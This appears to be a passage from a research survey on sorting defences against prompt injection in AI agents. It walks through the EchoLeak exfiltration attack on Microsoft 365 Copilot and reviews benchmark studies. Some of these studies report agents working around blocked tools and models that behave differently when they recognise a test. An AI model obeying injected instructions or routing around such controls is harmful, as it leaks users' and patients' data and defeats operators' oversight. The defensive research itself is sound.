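Auditors commonly sort controls by what they do about an unwanted event. Preventive controls are meant to stop it, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls repair its effects. Sorting controls this way makes it easy to see when detection is missing. If a hospital's list contains only preventive controls, nobody may notice a data leak until a patient complains. Sorting by precondition, execution and impact can hide that gap, because it has no separate category for detection.

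Conversely, "preventive" covers five of the seven measures in the table. A hospital could count a login key, device binding and encrypted connections as three preventive controls, although none of them affects a doctored article. The hospital would see the problem if it asked which part of this path each control changes.

#### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

In 2011, Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin described an intrusion as a chain of seven phases. The attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs malicious software, sets up remote control and finally acts on their objectives. For each phase, the defender considers six courses of action taken from military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The phases and courses of action form a grid.

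The grid has a separate category for deception. For example, no doctor has a reason to open a decoy record for a patient who doesn't exist, so any request for it is a strong sign of an attack. The decoy doesn't make the article less persuasive or protect a real patient. The kill chain also covers the attacker's preparations, which are left out of a path that starts when the attacker edits the article. Defenders can compare these preparations across intrusions to recognise the same group.

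Several phases fit the doctored article badly because the attacker installs no software and needs no remote control, so an analyst would have nothing to enter in those rows. The chain also ends with the attacker's objectives rather than a loss to a particular patient, which leaves no natural place for warning patients afterwards. Because the three-part path states the harm, it can include measures that help the victim without hindering the attacker.

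#### Bow-tie diagrams and Haddon's phases

A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle. Possible causes are on the left, with barriers that might prevent the event, and possible consequences are on the right, with barriers that might reduce them. Engineers use these diagrams for industrial hazards such as gas leaks.

A bow-tie diagram shows which barriers several attack paths share. A doctored article, a malicious patient message and a compromised translator can all make the assistant obey an attacker, which can then lead to leaked records, a changed prescription or an endless loop of tool calls. One bow-tie shows all three causes and all three consequences, while a three-part path shows only one route to one harm.

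But the left side groups together all controls that act before the central event. A list of approved articles and a filter for hidden instructions look alike there, although only the filter still works if a malicious article gets onto the list. A control's side also depends on which event is in the middle. The email allowlist is on the right if that event is obedience to the hidden instructions, but it would be on the left if the event were records leaving the hospital.

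William Haddon, an American physician who worked on road safety, similarly divided crashes into pre-event, event and post-event phases. Better brakes help prevent a crash, a seat belt reduces injury during it, and an ambulance helps afterwards. He combined the phases with the people involved, the vehicle and the surroundings, so the analyst also has to consider what drivers and road builders can do.

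His phases split damage limitation in a useful way. Opening only one patient's record per session works like a seat belt, because the hospital sets it up in advance and it acts during the attack. Warning patients belongs to the post-event phase, and requires staff and contact details to be ready. The three-part sorting puts both in one class, but it takes the attacker's choices into account. Unlike a crash, an attacker can look for the weakest barrier, and one who finds email blocked may try a web address instead.

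#### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) look at a much larger system, asking how society can reduce the harm from AI capabilities that are already spreading, since restricting them becomes harder as more people gain access. In their chain, someone uses AI in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence keeps it from causing the initial harm, and remedy reduces the wider effects.

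Applying their framework to the doctored article takes some interpretation, because it isn't meant for choosing a hospital's software settings. If the harmful use is the attempt to turn the assistant against the hospital's patients, the threat of prosecution counts as avoidance. The three-part path assumes that somebody will attack, so it has no place for measures that discourage the attempt. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme also has a clear place for remedies outside the hospital, such as help for patients when criminals later misuse their stolen data.

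At this scale, most of the hospital's technical choices are labelled "defence", including approved articles, filters, email restrictions and narrow data access. That may be enough detail for a government deciding whether to fund policing or victim support, but the engineer building the assistant needs more.

#### Sortings made for agents

Defences can also be sorted by where someone has to build them. In recent work on agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues distinguish defences in the model, confirmation by users, and controls in the surrounding system. Unlike the three-part sorting, this helps a hospital assign the work. For example, a filter and a doctor's approval can both harden the same execution step, but engineers have to maintain the filter and doctors have to spend time on the approvals.

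*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats the agent as an operating system and maps defences to its subsystems. Most of the defences deal with isolation or the supply chain, and fewer deal with identity and privilege. Such a map can reveal neglected parts of an agent, but a subsystem that looks well defended may still leave a particular attack path open.

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by four points at which they can enter an agent's working loop: when the agent adopts a skill (a package of instructions and scripts), when it is about to act, while the action runs, and when the result comes back. The doctored article enters at the last point, as a search result, and then influences the next action. A diagram with one execution step can easily leave out this loop.

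Wang and colleagues add that an agent may pursue a blocked objective by rewording a command, spreading it over several turns or switching tools. An attack tree shows these alternatives only if the analyst has drawn each one. Their monitor, ClawSentry, instead keeps a record of the effects it has refused. In a test with instructions hidden in legitimate tasks, ClawSentry reduced attack success from 39.55% to 2.61%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. These are the developers' own results, and because the system has several protections, they don't show how much the record contributed.

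## Evidence from a real vulnerability and from tests that record where attacks stop

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. EchoLeak shows that a real product was vulnerable, though Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

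In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed an attack on Copilot from public sources. The attacker is an outsider who can't log in to Copilot but can email an employee, and the email contains hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts internal data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software requests that address without a click, which sends the data to the attacker.

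| Part of the path | What happens | Control present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The email reaches an employee | Spam and malware filters | Assumed to let it through, as it is only text |
| Precondition | Copilot reads outside email together with internal files | None that separates them | – |
| Execution | Copilot follows the hidden instructions | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | Failed |
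| Execution | Copilot puts data into a link | A filter that removes outside links from answers | Failed |
| Execution | The employee's software requests the address | A list of sites from which it may load content | Failed |
| Final impact | Internal data reaches the attacker | The employee's own access rights | Held, but Copilot could read whatever the employee could |

The table omits Copilot's login check because the attack never had to pass it. The preconditions are ordinary features of the product, and nothing had "already gone wrong" before the email arrived, so EchoLeak fits Nagaraja and Bahsi's broader definition of a precondition better than their later wording. It is also a real example of the kind of attack that their prompt-injection diagrams leave out.

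If the path ends when the data reaches the attacker, all three failed controls harden the execution step. Each had a different gap. One missed the email because it read like a normal business request, the link filter missed one way of writing a link, and the list of permitted sites included a service that could pass the request on. Having three layers made the work harder, but the researchers still found the gaps one at a time.

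### What the official scores add

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS 3.1 base score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both classified it as a network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction.

The NVD's score of 7.5 matches the score of thirteen of Nagaraja and Bahsi's fifteen branches. With the ratings the two records share, FIRST's formula can produce Microsoft's 9.3 only if the scope changes and the attack causes a low loss as well as a high one. Microsoft and the NVD therefore seem to disagree about whether the attack crosses a security boundary. The same question applies to the healthcare assistant.

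In both official ratings for user interaction, an employee's question to Copilot counts as normal use. This supports Nagaraja and Bahsi, who score indirect injection the same way. FIRST's wording, however, suggests that an employee who asks Copilot a question takes part in the attack, and on that reading the NVD's score would be 6.5.

The complexity rating is less helpful to designers. A score of 7.5 or 9.3 requires low attack complexity, even though the researchers had to get past three controls. Under Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules, any one such control would raise the complexity to high and lower a 7.5 path to 5.9. A CVE describes an attack that already works, whereas a designer is scoring controls that nobody has yet tried to beat. A designer who gives an untested filter full credit may therefore score the path 1.6 points too low.

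A small change in the attack path can change which controls work. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click the link. A warning about suspicious links could have stopped that attack, but it would not help against EchoLeak, which required no click.

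The other flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker's website. Because the request came from the provider's servers, it might never appear in the records of the user's browser or company, and a list of permitted sites in the browser could not have blocked it.

### Where the repair and the proposed remedies act

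Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's material in certain contexts, which blocks an attacker's access. They also report that Copilot now removes some links and images from incoming content, which makes exploitation harder for an attacker whose email still gets in.

Most of the remedies that Reddy and Gujral propose also act on the execution step. The operator could mark outside text as untrusted, check answers for links and secrets before anyone sees them, shorten the list of permitted sites, or ask the user before contacting a new one. Another remedy, using only internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for outside ones, is an access-blocking control. Restricting what Copilot can read or locking the system down after a series of unusual requests would limit the damage.

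A grid in their paper matches eight remedies to six parts of the attack, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the remedies. One sentence describes the grid's entries as test results, although the researchers ran no experiments and the caption calls the grid theoretical. The grid also marks the internal-only default as failing to prevent the final leak, but elsewhere they argue that EchoLeak fails by design if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That argument is more convincing than the grid, because instructions that never reach the model can't make it build the link.

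Copilot also can't answer some questions using only internal sources. To tell an employee what a customer wants, for example, it has to read the customer's email. The remedy works best for questions about internal matters alone, and the software has to identify those questions.

### Why one success rate is not enough

If a vendor reports that 5% of attacks succeed, a hospital can't tell why the other 95% failed. The model may have refused, the agent's software may have blocked the action, or the agent may have tried to obey and made a mistake. These explanations call for different decisions. If only the software is stopping attacks, the hospital shouldn't loosen its rules, however reliable the model seems.

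*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) reports two sets of 20 attacks on different agents. The first set targeted the agent program hermes running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the model refused every time. In the second, against OpenClaw running Kimi K2.7 Code, the model carried out some or all of the malicious task every time, but no attack succeeded, which Han credits to OpenClaw's own restrictions. The success rate is 0% in both sets, so it doesn't show that the first agent could become unsafe if its model were replaced, or the second if its restrictions were removed.

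### Four outcomes instead of two

Han tested hermes, OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, each with five Chinese models, for 15 combinations. Han sent the attacks through Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets one agent send tasks to another. Each attack was meant to make the target install a program that would remain on the computer and accept the attacker's commands. Han ran three versions of the attack 20 times on every combination, for a total of 900 cases, and used another 100 cases to test warning labels.

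To find out what had stopped an attack, Han recorded all the traffic between the agent's software and its model. Another AI agent then judged every case twice. The two judgements agreed in 806 of the 900 cases, and a person decided the other 94.

| Outcome | Cases | Share | What stopped the attack | Class of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 451 | 50.1% | The model | Exploit-hardening |
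| Partly executed | 124 | 13.8% | The model, partway through | Exploit-hardening |
| Executed but intercepted | 82 | 9.1% | The agent's software | Exploit-hardening |
| Achieved | 243 | 27.0% | Nothing | None |

The model stopped 64% of the attacks, counting those it abandoned partway. It carried out the whole malicious task in 325 cases, and the agent's software intercepted about a quarter of those. Han warns that judges easily confuse partial execution with interception, so the split between the second and third rows is less certain than the number of successful attacks.

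The shares don't represent real-world rates, because Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes. A test in which every attack failed the same way could not be used to evaluate the measuring method. Han also gave every attacker a valid login and calls the success rates an upper bound for systems that let any logged-in agent submit any task. That claim is doubtful, because the attacks followed a fixed procedure and a real attacker could adapt to the agent's replies.

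The four outcomes subdivide only one of the three classes of control, exploit hardening, because every attack that failed did so during the execution step. Han deliberately left out access restrictions, since a rejected login would not fit any of the four outcomes. The outcomes also don't measure damage limitation, because a stolen file counts the same whether it contains one password or a thousand.

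The results are still useful for choosing among exploit-hardening controls. Each row below combines 300 cases:

| Agent software | Model refused | Attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| hermes | 69.3% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The models refused less often inside OpenClaw than inside Claude Code, yet attacks on OpenClaw succeeded only about half as often. An operator who looked only at refusals would pick Claude Code, where more attacks succeeded. The comparison may not apply to Claude Code as people normally use it, because Han ran it with other companies' models and it has no built-in support for Agent2Agent.

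Interception was rare partly because a blocked model often tried another way. When hermes stopped its file tool from writing to a protected place, the model sometimes wrote the file through the command line. The model can find such alternatives even if the attacker doesn't know about them, so the agent's software has to cover every equivalent action, just as the hospital has to close every route to the prompt channel.

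### The effect of labelling untrusted content

The same models refused far more often inside hermes. The recorded traffic suggested that this was because hermes puts a warning before each message from another agent to treat the message as untrusted and not to follow instructions embedded in it. OpenClaw only notes where the message came from, and Claude Code adds nothing.

Han tested such labels on hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 20 runs for each condition:

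| Source of the malicious content | Attack success without a warning | Attack success with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| The description of a tool | 95% | 0% |
| The agent's memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

The labels harden the execution step, because the attacker's text still reaches the model but is less likely to work. Han treats them as part of a separate "envelope" layer, which covers everything an operator decides about a channel before its content reaches the model. That layer also includes rules about who may submit tasks, so it combines exploit-hardening and access-blocking controls. This can make sense when one engineering team is responsible for both.

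A hospital should expect a smaller effect than this test found. Han chose this combination because its results differed so much between agent programs, and no successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The test also can't show which part of the warning's wording matters, because the warning both labels messages and tells the model not to reveal secrets.

The attacks were also not designed to get around the labels. Spotlighting, a similar defence, looked strong until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks. Han's result is a good reason to add a label, which takes little effort, but not to remove other controls.

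### Attacks that begin but never finish

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that separates the start of an attack from its completion. It tests agents that use websites, on private copies of a software-development site and a discussion forum. The attacker can only write posts, issues and comments, as any member of the public could. The 21 attacker goals include deleting a project and changing a user's email address. Combining each goal with two ordinary user tasks and two wordings of the injection gives 84 test cases.

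A language model judged whether the agent had deviated from the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal. Agents began to follow the injection in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its defences, but the attacker achieved their goal in only 0% to 17%.

Evtimov and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks started and attacks completed mainly to the agents' limited ability, which they call "security through incompetence", rather than to a security control. Hijacked agents clicked the wrong button, forgot what they were doing or went back to the user's task. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained to rank the sources of its instructions began to follow 53.6% of the injections but completed none. It also completed only 29.8% of the users' own tasks.

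An operator can't rely on this kind of protection, because it disappears as agents improve. Attacks in the test succeeded most often against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which followed 85.7% of the injections and reached the attacker's goal in 16.7% of cases. The tested models are all older, and these rates are out of date because newer models are more capable but also refuse more injections. The difference between following an injection and reaching the attacker's goal still matters when an operator upgrades an agent, since a more capable model can complete more attacks even if it follows fewer injections.

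Later researchers found other reasons an attack might fail without a control stopping it. In one WASP task, the agent only has to leave a standard comment on an issue, so it can finish without reading the text that contains the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this with a task in which the right comment depends on the text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that an agent may seem to resist an injection only because following it is too much work.

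The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *WARP*, a study of six leading models, found that when asked, they classified more than half of the recorded runs on each of four benchmarks as evaluations. Adding an explicit sign that the run was a test lowered attack success by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark, so some refusals in such tests may not occur in normal use.

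*ceLLMate* (2025) avoids many of these problems by taking the model out of the test. It uses scripts to carry out WASP's attacker goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would, and checks whether a sandbox blocks the forbidden actions. An agent's refusal or mistakes therefore can't make the sandbox look better. However, the case study includes only goals that the active rules forbid, so it can show that the sandbox enforces those rules, but not that an operator would have written the right ones.

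### Grading the harm

None of these outcomes records how bad a successful attack was. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades each run by the worst action the agent took for the attacker:

| Level | Worst result |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | An attempted harmful action that a control blocked |
| L2 | A reversible action that affects only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affects only the user |
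| L4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New privileges, such as lasting access to a file |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

A program assigns the level from the agent's recorded tool calls. It compares details such as email addresses with the attacker's stated target, so that an ordinary email doesn't count as an attack. Owiredu-Ashley applied the program to 410 runs of AgentDojo's office tasks with four models. Three of the models never took a harmful action in the undefended runs, so the informative results all come from GPT-4o mini.

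One defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, and attack success fell from 40% to 0% by AgentDojo's own check. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent delivered the attacker's message by inviting an outside address to a calendar event. AgentDojo's check missed this because it tested only for an email, while Owiredu-Ashley's program graded the run L4. Removing the email tool blocked only one of several ways to send a message out, just as sandboxing the OpenClaw agent left it able to send email.

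Spotlighting lowered GPT-4o mini's attack success from 48% to 40%, but runs at the two highest levels rose from one in 50 to three in 50. Owiredu-Ashley presents this as evidence that the defence reduces the number of attacks while making the worst ones more severe. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance. The 50 undefended runs give a more solid result. The program found harmful actions in 35 of them, while AgentDojo's check counted only 24 successes.

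The scale captures some damage-limiting controls. If a file store keeps old versions, a deletion becomes reversible and falls from L3 to L2. The scale misses other such controls because its levels describe the kind of harm, not the amount. For example, sending an outsider 200,000 patient records is L4, the same as sending 30. The order of the levels is also debatable in a hospital, where permanently deleting a patient's only allergy record (L3) could be much worse than sending a harmless message to an outsider (L4).

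Han regards the two methods as complementary, since one grades the harm and the other identifies who stopped the attack. Using both would give a defender a much better record than a success rate. But it still wouldn't test controls that block access, because in both studies the attacker's text has already reached the agent when the test begins.

### Whether people can use the diagrams

The people who choose and pay for controls also have to understand the decomposition, and in a hospital many of them are not programmers. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) tested whether such people can read and draw attack-defense trees.

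The study included 102 undergraduates at Leiden University. Of these, 53 studied computer science and had about three years of programming experience on average. The other 49, mostly students of law, governance and policy, had about two and a half months on average. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture, followed by an optional quiz and a take-home assignment. In the assignment, the students drew one tree from a set of components, one from a written description and one for an attack of their own choosing.

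The groups performed similarly on most measures. Of the 89 trees drawn from the description, 57 matched the original on all seven features counted, such as the numbers of attack and defence nodes. The share of matches was almost the same in both groups. The trees that students designed themselves were also similar in quality. Both groups found the diagrams useful for communicating about attacks, and most students said they would like to see them again.

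Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a limited technical background is enough and that the trees are highly effective for both groups. The quiz gives less reason for confidence:

| Topic | Limited background, correct | Computer science, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Root nodes | 91% | 89% |
| Leaf nodes | 40% | 70% |
| Defence nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

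Only the difference on leaf nodes was statistically significant, but it matters for the scoring scheme because Nagaraja and Bahsi assign their scores to the leaves. On the last two topics, both groups gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The participants were also volunteers from a graded course, with somewhat better marks than their classmates. The study's examples contained no technical jargon, which probably helped. In an earlier experiment by Lallie and colleagues, computer scientists did much better with similar diagrams, and Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that the technical labels in those diagrams were partly responsible. A hospital that shows a tree to its managers should therefore label a step "someone steals a nurse's password" rather than use the name of an exploit.

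Other studies address much the same question. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) reports that users understood attack-defense trees well enough and liked them. A later laboratory study, *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), compared the trees with attack graphs and with CORAS, another kind of risk diagram, again for people with a limited technical background.

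### The missing test

None of this research tests whether splitting attacks into preconditions, execution and impact leads analysts to choose better controls, and no such test seems to have been published. The closest evidence is about finding threats. Schiele and Gadyatskaya cite experiments in which people analysed attacks better with attack trees than with misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse a system. Finding more attacks should help in choosing controls, but an analyst with a complete tree can still spend the budget on the wrong ones.

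In a direct test, two groups of analysts would get the same system, budget, time and list of available controls. One group would work from an ordinary threat list and the other from three-part paths. Testers would then attack each group's design and compare the losses. The equal time limit matters because the paths take longer to draw, and analysts with a list could use the extra hours to study the controls.

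Researchers could also check whether a path's score predicts how often attacks along it succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi's published baseline isn't much use for this, because its scores hardly vary. The scores after the analyst adds controls would be more useful, because they vary more and lead to testable predictions. For instance, the method rates field markers in the prompt as more effective than a doctor's approval, and a test on a working assistant could show fairly quickly whether that ranking is right.

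In the easiest study, several analysts would independently sort the same controls. If they often disagreed even with the attacker's starting position and goal fixed, the three classes would be a poor basis for comparing defences across organisations.
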